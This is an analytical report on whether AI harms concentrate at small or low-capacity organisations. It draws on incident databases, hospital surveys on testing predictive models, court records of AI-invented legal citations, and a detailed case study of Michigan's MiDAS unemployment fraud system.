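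### How severe, and from what kind of system

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AIID's reports. About half describe intentional harm, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. The other half or so can be used to study deployers whose systems failed by accident. The tracker classes 26% of incidents as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

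The tracker also grades the severity of each harm, and users can filter for severe or catastrophic cases and sort them by risk domain or intent. The filters MIT names don't include the deployer's size, so the grades can't show whether the severe incidents happened at weak organisations. MIT treats the patterns as only indicative, since people report incidents voluntarily.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that harm so far has correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that many incidents involved systems built for a single task. This suggests that low-capacity deployers may face risks even when they run simple software. Hoffmann identified six ways in which AI leads to harm by drawing on a review of more than 200 AIID incidents. Because those incidents were not a random sample,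 Hoffmann then tested the categories on a random sample of 200.

Two of Hoffmann's six mechanisms, the failure of human oversight and "integration harm", depend heavily on the deployer's staff. Integration harm is unintended damage caused by putting a system into a particular setting. Both could happen at a benefits office with very basic software, so a rule that applies only above a computing-power threshold would miss them. Hoffmann suspects that the AIID under-represents integration harm because it is less spectacular than deliberate misuse.

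But the weak correlation also doesn't account for how much each system has been used. Organisations have used single-purpose systems for longer than powerful general ones, so a single-purpose system could be safer per use and still appear in more incidents.

### Where a small deployer's failure drops out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through to reach a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture, and scope. They don't discuss the size of the deployer, but a small deployer's failures seem less likely than a large one's to pass through all six.

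*Detection* can be harder for organisations that handle few cases. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, an agency that handles 20,000 cases a week turns away 200 people wrongly and will start to see similar complaints, while an office that handles 100 cases a year turns away one person, who may put it down to bad luck. Automated monitoring is only a partial solution, even for cloud companies with plenty of engineers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A small office whose clerk knows every applicant may be better at noticing errors.

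*Attribution* means recognising that AI played a part. When a famous company's chatbot insults someone, AI's role is obvious, but a clinic that buys scheduling software may not know that it contains an AI model. Employees who use ChatGPT without permission also have a good reason not to mention it when something goes wrong. People probably often mistake AI errors at low-capacity deployers for ordinary clerical errors.

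Recording takes work too. According to Sidhu and colleagues, investigators need to know how people used the system, what anyone changed after it went live and who approved it. A two-person department is unlikely to keep all these records. Public bodies have an advantage over small businesses because many must keep records by law, but a record of a decision may not include how the software reached it.

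Disclosure is a weak point for deployers of every size. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified the responses reported in thousands of database entries and had to add a category called "Avoidance & Denial" to its initial list of mitigation measures.

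Large deployers can't count on their incidents staying out of public view, because reporters, regulators and lawyers are watching them. A small deployer may have only a local newspaper watching it, or no newspaper at all. In the Minnesota water attacks, most of the affected systems were never publicly identified. Legal reporting duties don't guarantee that incidents become public either. Under the EU AI Act, organisations must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that those authorities have no mandate to publish the reports.

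*Capture* depends on who reads the story. Richards and colleagues estimate that only a very small fraction of the AI incidents in the press reach the AIID, and almost all of those come from English-language media. A national story is more likely to be submitted than a local one, though contributors who pursue a theme can partly offset this. Someone collecting police technology cases, for example, might well submit one from a small town. The OECD monitor doesn't rely on volunteers to find stories, so it may under-represent small deployers somewhat less. But its four-day window raises the count for large deployers, since their scandals stay in the news longer.

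*Scope* covers whether an event fits the database's definition and how many incidents it counts as. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count the harm when one model fails across many separate deployments as an open problem. If a vendor's product fails in 200 towns, an editor might reasonably record one incident under the vendor's name, which would leave the 200 small deployers out of the database. Incident counts also understate large failures. The AIID lists MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, as one incident, however many people it accused.

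Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these stages multiply. If a large deployer's failure has a 90% chance of getting through each of the six stages and a small deployer's has an 80% chance, 53% of the large deployer's failures reach the database but only 26% of the small deployer's, about half the rate. The true figures are unknown, and both are probably much lower.

### Shares without a denominator

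Suppose that large deployers account for 30% of the incidents in a database and small ones for 70%. Whether this supports the hypothesis depends on what share of the AI systems in use belongs to large deployers.

If large deployers account for 30% of the incidents in a database and run 60% of all deployments, their relative rate (share of incidents divided by share of deployments) is 0.5. Small deployers, with 70% of the incidents and 40% of deployments, have a relative rate of 1.75, which is 3.5 times as high. If large deployers run only 10% of deployments, the same database gives them a relative rate of 3 and small deployers about 0.78, so large deployers have nearly four times the incident rate. The two rates are equal when large deployers run 30% of deployments.

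Adjusting for under-reporting changes the answer again. The last column of this table shows the result if an incident at a large deployer is twice as likely to reach the database as one at a small deployer, as in the funnel example.

| Large deployers' share of deployments | Higher incident rate, taking the records at face value | Higher incident rate, if large deployers' incidents are twice as likely to be on record |
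|---|---|---|
| 60% | Small, 3.5 times | Small, 7 times |
| 30% | Equal | Small, 2 times |
| 10% | Large, 3.9 times | Large, 1.9 times |

Correcting for under-reporting always strengthens the case that AI harms concentrate at the organisations least able to manage them, but in the bottom row the correction is not large enough to support that conclusion. We can't tell from the 30% figure which row is correct.

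Mengesha and colleagues give an example of how far counts and rates can diverge. AIID entries in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using percentages published by OpenAI and estimates of weekly chatbot use in the United States, they also estimated how many US conversations went wrong in this way. That number rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the number of conversations in which people sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough and assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but the database alone would have suggested that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

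The same case shows why the number of entries is a poor guide to total harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Two entries accounted for nearly all of them because they summarised a widespread problem, while others described one person each.

Incident rates also depend on what the number of incidents is divided by. A town's benefits software and a national agency's each count as one deployment, although the agency's may decide a thousand times as many cases. Large deployers could easily have a higher incident rate per system but a lower rate per decision. The rate per system matters to someone choosing which organisations to inspect, while the rate per decision matters more to a person waiting for a decision.

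Even without a denominator, incident records give a minimum for how much harm has occurred and, as in Hoffmann's work, show how failures unfold. They also rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that serious AI harm is mainly a problem of organisations without money or expertise, at least for the cases the public knows about. Some of the world's richest companies appear in more than a third of the AIID. But incident counts can't establish whether a given system is more likely to do harm when the organisation using it is less able to manage it.

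The databases contain even less information about attacks on organisations. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and could not classify the trend, because attackers don't announce what they do and failed attempts go unreported.

### The study that would settle it

Much of the work for a better test is already done. Allmendinger and colleagues released their data and coding instructions, which cover each deployer's status and who answers for the incident (a listed company, a private AI company, another company, a public body, a person or nobody named), but not organisation size. Size could also be added to the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose *Entity Exploration and Curation* describes a graph that already links developers, deployers and alleged victims.

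A researcher would first remove the scammers, private users and people testing chatbots, leaving organisations that used AI in their own work. The researcher would then look up each organisation's headcount and its revenue or budget, and record, where possible, whether it had technical staff and anyone with the power to stop the system. Many deployers will be impossible to identify. The simplest way to handle them is to run the comparison twice, counting them all as small and then all as large, and see whether the answer changes.

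The denominator is harder to establish because nobody is likely to count every AI deployment in the world, so the study should start with one use in one place. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For example, the study could ask how many people whose benefits claims go through fraud-detection software in US counties wrongly lose their payments each year. Contracts and a survey of counties could show which counties use such software and how many claims it handles. Starting from a list of deployers, as studies that compare them by size do, also means that an incident does not have to become news before the study can count it.

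The study would still have to correct for failures that nobody reported. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate unseen cases by comparing two lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 80 and they share 40, the total is probably around 200. This works only if the lists are independent. The AIID and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same news stories, so they overlap more than independent lists would and the estimate would be too low. A better check is to pick some small and some large counties at random, review a sample of their decisions by hand and count the wrongful ones that had never been reported.

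The results could then separate capacity from scale, because they would give the rate of wrongful decisions per thousand claims in both small and large counties. But the data may be too poor for this. Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and in some sectors the answer may be unknown.

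## Small and large deployers compared: hospitals, law firms and local governments

No one has yet counted AI failures at small and large organisations doing the same job, so the closest evidence comes from comparisons within a single field. Surveys of US hospitals show which ones test their AI systems, but not what happens to patients at those that don't. Court records document harm by showing which lawyers have filed papers containing AI-invented citations, but they don't show how many lawyers use AI.

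### Which hospitals test their models

Many US hospitals use predictive AI to estimate risks, such as a patient deteriorating or missing an appointment. A model that predicts well at one hospital can fail at another with different patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, gives the example of the records company Epic's model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scored 0.63 in an outside evaluation, far below its advertised performance. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. A hospital can check for this problem by testing a model on its own patients' records.

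In January 2025, the journal *Health Affairs* published one of the first national analyses of which hospitals test their predictive models for accuracy and bias, by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues. They used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to a multi-hospital system or built their own models. Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources were buying "off the shelf" models that may have been designed for very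 different patients.

The US government's health technology office, ONC, compared the 2023 and 2024 answers. The testing figures in this table appear to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Users that tested for accuracy, 2023 | Users that tested for accuracy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% |
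| Under 100 beds | 59% | 61% | 65% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% | 74% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Customer of the leading records vendor | 90% | 69% | 80% |
| Customer of another vendor | 50% | 53% | 52% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those that belong to a system grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in a single year, while the gap between the smallest and largest hospitals was only nine points in 2024. This fits the idea that capacity matters more than size, since a 40-bed hospital in a large system can call on the system's data scientists and an independent hospital of the same size can't. It also fits the economic prediction that small deployers will skip a precaution that costs them as much as it costs large ones, because a system can spread the cost of one test over many hospitals.

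Testing varied almost as much by vendor as by whether a hospital belonged to a system. The leading vendor may make testing easier, or hospitals that can afford its product may also be able to afford testers. ONC's figures can't separate these explanations because they compare hospitals on one characteristic at a time, and many independent hospitals are also small, rural and customers of other vendors.

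Some of the gap may come from how the survey works. It asks whether a hospital has evaluated its models on data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes because its parent system ran a test on patients in a city. One person, usually the chief information officer, answers for the whole hospital. In 2024, respondents at 15% of hospitals using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and only about 3% said that nobody had. A low figure for independent hospitals could partly reflect respondents who didn't know, which would still be a sign of weak oversight, but a different problem from not testing the models.

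About half of hospitals didn't answer the survey in 2024, and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that these were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers correct for this by giving more weight to similar hospitals that did respond. But weighting can't correct for hospitals whose IT staff were too busy to respond and may also have been too busy to do any testing.

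Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip testing because of cost, underestimating the possible harm, a lack of technical capacity, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. More money would not remove every obstacle, because rural providers have too little good data to evaluate models robustly, as *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, found. Suppose a hospital treats 20 sepsis cases a year and its model catches 60% of them on average. The expected number caught is 12, but it could easily be 10 or 14 by chance, so a year of careful checking might not show whether a poor result came from a bad model or from chance.

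### From weaker testing to harm

Independent hospitals test predictive AI less than system members do, but they also use it less. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, and 59% of those users didn't report consistent accuracy testing. About 22% of all independent hospitals were therefore using predictive AI without reporting consistent testing, compared with 21% of system members, so patients at the two kinds of hospital were about equally likely to be at one that did so. System members made up about 69% of hospitals in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), so they account for roughly two-thirds of the hospitals using predictive AI this way.

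That calculation counts a hospital with one untested scheduling tool the same as a hospital with ten untested clinical tools. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the gap in testing is also a gap in harm. Weaker hospitals take fewer precautions per deployment, but they also deploy less AI, which partly offsets the risk.

This protection may not last. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that the share of hospitals using generative AI, mostly to write up notes from recordings of appointments, rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. Independent and low-margin hospitals were still less likely to use it. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that critical access hospitals, which are tiny and remote, were about eight percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI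 but no less likely to use generative AI.

In 2024, Everson and colleagues found that the hospitals that tested their predictive models least were not the earliest users of generative AI, as might be expected if weak hospitals were rushing ahead. They counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital applied to most of its predictive models. Generative AI was already in use at 28% of the hospitals with none of these checks, 61% of those with one and 40% of those with all three. Another 40% of the hospitals with all three planned to start within a year. These hospitals may have been adopting the technology more cautiously, while most of those with no checks had not yet taken it up.

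None of these surveys followed patients. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* summarises the closest evidence on outcomes, an observational study of 70 quality measures from 2022 to 2025. Hospitals using AI had favourable trends in pneumonia deaths and hospital-acquired conditions, but unfavourable ones in readmissions and in following sepsis treatment rules. The study compared hospitals by whether they used AI, not by whether they tested it, and it can't show that AI caused either trend.

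Less testing leads to more harm only if the untested models perform worse and staff act on the models' mistakes. A purchased model can perform much worse than its buyers expect, as Epic's sepsis model did. But nurses who have learned to ignore an unreliable alarm will not be misled by it, although they may also miss its correct warnings. Researchers could test the connection by linking the survey to patient records and comparing hospitals that tested a model locally with hospitals that run the same model without local testing.

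### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes "hallucinate" court cases that don't exist, and lawyers who fail to check have cited them to judges. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with the problem. It held 2,334 cases when the ABA Journal profiled him on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

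The database doesn't record law firm size, so Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked it up for the 114 US cases up to early October 2025 in which a lawyer or paralegal was responsible (*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total.

Whether 90% is high depends on how many lawyers work in such practices. According to *Stat Of The Week*, an old Above the Law post using American Bar Association data, 95% of US law firms have 20 lawyers or fewer. Measured per firm, small practices aren't overrepresented in Pfefferkorn's sample. Larger firms were 11 of its 127 private firms (9%), compared with 5% of all US firms.

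A firm of 1,000 lawyers files far more papers than a solo lawyer, so a rate per lawyer is fairer than a rate per firm. Small firms must employ a smaller share of lawyers than their share of firms. If they employ three-quarters of the lawyers in private practice, their lawyers appear in Pfefferkorn's sample about 3.5 times as often as lawyers at larger firms. If they employ half, the figure is more than ten times. The rates are equal only if small firms employ about 91% of lawyers. A rate per court filing would be better still, and might narrow the gap, because many lawyers at large firms write contracts and rarely do court work.

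Large firms make the same mistake. Two of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, have more than 1,000 lawyers each, and nine others have between 26 and 700. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026. Pfefferkorn's sample is also getting old, and the mix of firms may have changed. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in the database as of October 12, 2026.

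People without lawyers appear even more often, accounting for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count, or 59%. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which uses some 2.8 million filings, found that they brought about 17% of federal civil suits after generative AI became widely available, up from 11% before. The two shares are only roughly comparable because the database also covers state courts and defendants, but that mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People without lawyers aren't organisations, so strictly they fall outside the hypothesis, but their cases show what happens when the user has no legal training and no colleague to ask.

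A typical payment also takes a larger share of revenue at a small practice than at a large firm, even if incidents are no more frequent there. The median payment recorded in US entries involving lawyers is $3,000 by Vaquill's count, which includes awards of legal fees as well as penalties. That would be 2% of a year's revenue for a solo lawyer taking in $150,000, but a negligible share for a firm with 1,000 lawyers. Clients may lose more than either. Pfefferkorn points out that some depend on their lawyer in a criminal trial or a case that could end their parental rights.

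### More use, less help or easier detection

Small practices could account for most of the records because they use AI more. This explanation doesn't fit hospitals, where the weaker ones use AI less, but it may fit law. A solo lawyer with too many cases has more reason to let a chatbot write a brief than a partner with five junior colleagues does. If lawyers at small firms used AI for court papers twice as often as those at larger firms, the 3.5-fold gap per lawyer would shrink to 1.75-fold per use. A survey of how often lawyers draft filings with AI, broken down by firm size, would show how much of the gap this explains.

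Small practices may also have nobody to catch the mistake. Lawyers have told courts that they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?*), and Pfefferkorn describes small-firm lawyers handling heavy caseloads with little support. This explanation restates the hypothesis, because the capacity to manage AI includes having people who can check its output. A large firm's chatbot may invent just as many cases, but a junior lawyer may delete them before the firm files the brief.

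Extra staff don't always help. In some of Pfefferkorn's cases, local lawyers filed briefs that another firm had drafted, an arrangement in which each side can assume the other has checked the work.

Better tools can replace only some of that help. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that paid research tools from Lexis and Westlaw gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could check citations instead. Their best system, built on GPT-5, caught 84% of the errors they had planted in excerpts from legal briefs, but it also raised many false alarms that someone has to look into. It missed some errors because the records needed to detect them are in commercial databases, which also puts filers without a subscription at a disadvantage.

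Improvements to the underlying models would reach every user without anyone hiring a checker. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better models and tools for the fall. The fall may not continue. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and found that the share of invented citations fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Their count of bad filings was still growing, but Charlotin's figures are more recent.

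Easier detection could also explain part of the pattern. An invented citation enters the database only if a judge addresses it in a decision, which usually requires someone to have looked up the case. Pfefferkorn found that the plaintiff's lawyer was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. Small plaintiffs' firms often sue companies or insurers, whose lawyers have the time and the subscriptions to check every citation. A fake case in a dispute between two solo lawyers may go unnoticed.

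Vaquill describes rulings in which courts told sanctioned lawyers that they would probably have received lighter penalties if they had admitted their errors sooner. A large firm with a plan for handling errors might correct a filing before the judge writes much about it, which would keep some large-firm errors out of the database. But large firms also tend to face well-funded opponents who check everything, and reporters like to cover famous firms' mistakes. It is unclear which effect is stronger. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings from firms of each size would remove the problem. Liu and colleagues' system could do much of the initial checking, since it has already found citation errors in briefs that predate language models. Running it on older briefs would also show how many mistakes lawyers made without AI.

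### Local governments as owners and buyers

Some hospitals belong to states, counties or cities, so the hospital survey also shows how public owners compare with private ones. In 2024, 53% of government-owned hospitals that used predictive AI tested it for accuracy, against 72% of non-profit ones. The non-profit rate had risen by 12 points in a year, while the government-owned rate had not improved. Government-owned hospitals were also less likely to monitor the AI after launch (48% against 56%). But, like independent hospitals, they were less likely to use predictive AI in the first place, so the share of all hospitals running it without consistent accuracy testing was similar for both groups, at about 21% of government-owned hospitals and 22% of non-profit ones.

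Local governments barely appear in the court filings. Only two of the 129 entries in Pfefferkorn's sample were public offices: a public defender and lawyers for a county. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* describes public defenders' offices as chronically understaffed, so if harms concentrate at the organisations least able to manage them, more of these offices should appear. But two entries are too few to estimate a rate, and even an understaffed office would not appear if it had barely started using AI.

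Most government AI comes from outside vendors, so the purchase is a government's main chance to test it or negotiate over it. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. They found that purchasing practices rooted in decades-old laws and norms determine which AI a city acquires and who has power over it afterwards. A city's ability to insist on a test therefore depends on its purchasing rules as well as its budget, and the wrong rules could leave a rich city as unable as a poor one to insist on testing.

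Seven cities are too few to compare large with small, and the interviews did not measure harm to residents. They also included only people with a role in overseeing AI purchases. A town of 1,700 people may have nobody with that job, and a clerk may simply accept a new feature when the old software updates.

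## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had resources that most small towns lack, including staff lawyers, consultants to help write specifications and about $47 million for a computer system. In October 2013 that system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began issuing fraud findings without anyone checking them. The state later reviewed 62,784 findings and withdrew about 70% of them, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by Michigan Public (2017). But the agency had laid off about a third of its staff a year before the launch, so whether the case supports the hypothesis depends on how much of the failure the layoffs caused.

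### Why Michigan bought it

By 2010, after the recession, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors had also found that it may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, a University of Michigan explainer. Its software ran on a 30-year-old mainframe. Most accounts put the price of MiDAS at $47 million. A later audit put spending at $60.8 million, according to McClallen's *Audit*, but that figure may include work done after the launch.

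People accused of fraud later sued the contractors and several officials, and the court records show each party's role. The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions helped write the tender and managed the project. FAST Enterprises adapted its off-the-shelf tax software and agreed to produce the templates for letters and questionnaires. The agency supplied the rules for deciding who had committed fraud and had the final say over them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*.

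The tender required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in its later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Yet CSG advised that in fraud cases the system should only recommend a decision, which an examiner would review. The agency did not follow that advice.

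The layoffs came after these choices. FAST signed its contract in August 2011, and a year later the agency cut 432 of its roughly 1,200 workers, including 177 part-time temporary staff, according to Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*. The state said federal money for running the programme falls when unemployment does, CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) reported. Caseloads had halved since 2009, so the remaining staff did not necessarily have more claims each. But the agency was already struggling in August 2012, before most of the permanent staff being laid off had left, when it answered fewer than 10% of more than a million calls.

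### How MiDAS reached a fraud finding

MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported paying them. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, so when weekly figures were missing, the agency spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. CSG had recommended this practice, known as *income spreading*, for cases where the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

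Kevin Grifka, an electrician, lost his job in February 2014. According to a federal lawsuit described by Bridge Magazine, he had earned $9,407.13 that quarter before the layoff and nothing after it. Spread over 13 weeks, that is about $724 a week, so he appeared to be hiding a wage in the weeks when he had no job and was claiming benefits.

Once MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the system recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The form did not warn people that silence would count as fraud, although the old questionnaire had done so and CSG had advised making the warning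 clearer.

MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. It then sent notices that cut off any current benefits and demanded repayment plus a penalty, generally four times the overpayment if that was $500 or more. MiDAS sent Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, a questionnaire on February 12, 2015. She said she never received it. Two weeks after sending it, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. It recorded her as having earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, and demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay $18,824 in penalties. She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

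Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, then seized state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from people's wages. Many people missed the deadline because MiDAS also searched claims up to six years old. A worker who had been back at work since 2009 had little reason to check an unemployment account, and the agency might no longer have the right address.

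MiDAS followed fixed rules at every step, in what the court called a "logic tree", and could not assess whether a claimant had meant to deceive. The judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the contractors said that it used none, though the AI Incident Database includes it. Fixed rules do not make inferences, so MiDAS fits the EU's definition of AI poorly, and "automated decision system" is a better name. It is therefore weak evidence about how often AI models make mistakes, but better evidence about what happens when an agency acts on a computer's output without reviewing it, because a claimant who has lost pay cannot tell whether a rule or a model was responsible.

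### What happened to the people accused

Jason Doss, a Ford worker, learned of his fraud finding in March 2015 when he saw that a quarter of his pay was missing. The agency said he owed $84,000, apparently over benefits he had already defended successfully before a judge. By February 2017 it had taken more than $14,000 from him. Nancy DeRocco's alleged overpayment of about $3,000 grew to more than $14,000 with penalties and interest. The agency refused her request for a hardship waiver, saying it could not waive a debt that arose from fraud, and she filed for bankruptcy. Carr reports that others lost homes and vehicles, and some still failed credit checks years later. The state also brought criminal charges against 186 people and dropped the charges in 2017.

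Some of those accused had a chance to object. In 2023, a federal appeals court found that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and appeal rights before losing any money, and that none had lost ongoing benefits (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The court was deciding whether two officials had broken clearly established law in those four cases, so the ruling doesn't settle how much warning other claimants had.

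### Reconciling the numbers

The best-known figure is a 93% error rate, but the state published several others. Each covers a different set of findings.

| Source of the figure | Findings covered | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, February 2016 | Fraud findings that claimants appealed to a judge | 92% |
| First state review, December 2016 | 22,427 that the computer made alone | 93% |
| Progress report, May 2017 | 14,454 with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
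| Final review, August 2017 | 40,195 that the computer made alone | 85% |
| Final review, August 2017 | 22,589 that went on to an investigator | 44% |
| Final review, August 2017 | All 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% comes from 20,965 withdrawn findings out of 22,427, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). By the final review, the state had counted 40,195 computer-only findings and withdrawn 85% of them. If the first 22,427 were among these and their results stood, the state withdrew about 74% of the rest. The 92% covers only people who appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than those who didn't. It also includes cases that judges dismissed, changed or sent back, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

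These rates measure how often MiDAS's accusations failed, not the chance that it would wrongly accuse a given claimant. Calculating that chance would require the number of claims it searched.

The number of people is also uncertain. Early in 2017 the agency referred to about 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave a final count of 49,910 people, including those in 4,955 cases that had already been through appeals. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) put the number of people whose findings the state had reversed at nearly 40,000. The figure of 40,000 is therefore about right for people wrongly accused but too low for everyone accused. The AI Incident Database's figure of over 34,000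 appears to be 85% of the 40,195 cases decided by computer alone, which leaves out wrongful findings that involved staff.

Some people wrongly accused of fraud still owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In the May 2017 batch, it owed refunds in only 13% of reversals. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. But the penalty depended on intent, so someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake should have owed only $1,000, and a fraud finding raised that to $5,000.

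### Did human involvement help?

The agency withdrew 85% of computer-only findings and 44% of those that went to an investigator. The difference suggests that human review reduced errors, but some of it may come from the cases themselves. If the agency sent investigators the cases that looked most like real fraud, more of their findings would have stood whatever the investigators did. The agency did not assign cases at random, so the effect of the investigators could be larger or smaller than 41 percentage points.

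The 44% is arguably the more telling figure, because almost 10,000 findings failed even though staff had taken part. This was partly because staff applied the same rules as the computer, and partly because some of their "involvement" was only typing. In December 2014, for example, an employee entered answers that a claimant, Hyon Pak, had written by hand more than two years earlier, and opened the fraud cases. About four hours later MiDAS closed them with findings of fraud, which the agency eventually reversed. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside almost every step. Her questionnaire went to an address where she said she no longer lived, and nobody sent it again after she gave the agency her new address. She won her appeal in 2017.

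Neither of these cases had a human reviewer with the time, information and authority to overturn a decision. An employee who must treat a missing reply as fraud does not have the authority to decide otherwise.

### Was the agency too weak to run it?

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, May 2017) gives the best breakdown of what went wrong. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on income spreading, or averaging wages. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after the decision. More staff could plausibly have prevented most of the errors in these last two groups, which make up 22.5% of the reversals, by phoning claimants or opening the post. More staff would not have prevented the income-spreading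 errors as long as the agency told them to average wages. The breakdown covers only cases with some staff involvement, and follow-up calls might have prevented a larger share of the computer-only errors.

Staff shortages made things worse. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation, found that some records from the old mainframe had not transferred properly and that MiDAS could not read faxes scanned into another system. One judge threw out a fraud finding because the claimant's fax had never reached MiDAS. CSG reported in September 2014 that cases from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload. If more staff had been answering the phones, claimants might have corrected such errors before the agency took their wages.

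The agency could have afforded to check its fraud findings. The state recorded 25,472 fraud cases in 2015, the busiest year. If each had taken an examiner three hours, about 42 full-time staff could have reviewed them all. At $100,000 per person, that would have cost $4.2 million a year, less than a tenth of the price of MiDAS. Understaffing also doesn't explain why the agency wanted decisions made without staff, because the tender called for them before the layoffs.

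Penalty revenue is a possible motive. The fund that received the penalties grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $155 million, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2017), a partisan outlet citing the state legislature's fiscal agency. A month earlier, World Socialist Web Site (2016) reported that lawmakers were moving $10 million from the fund into the state budget, and it blamed tax cuts for the budget shortfall. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. The state gained from fraud findings, but this evidence doesn't show that officials chose the rules for that reason. Michigan later refunded $20.8 million, about a seventh of the fund's growth, so the wrongful findings that the state acknowledged can't account for most of that growth.

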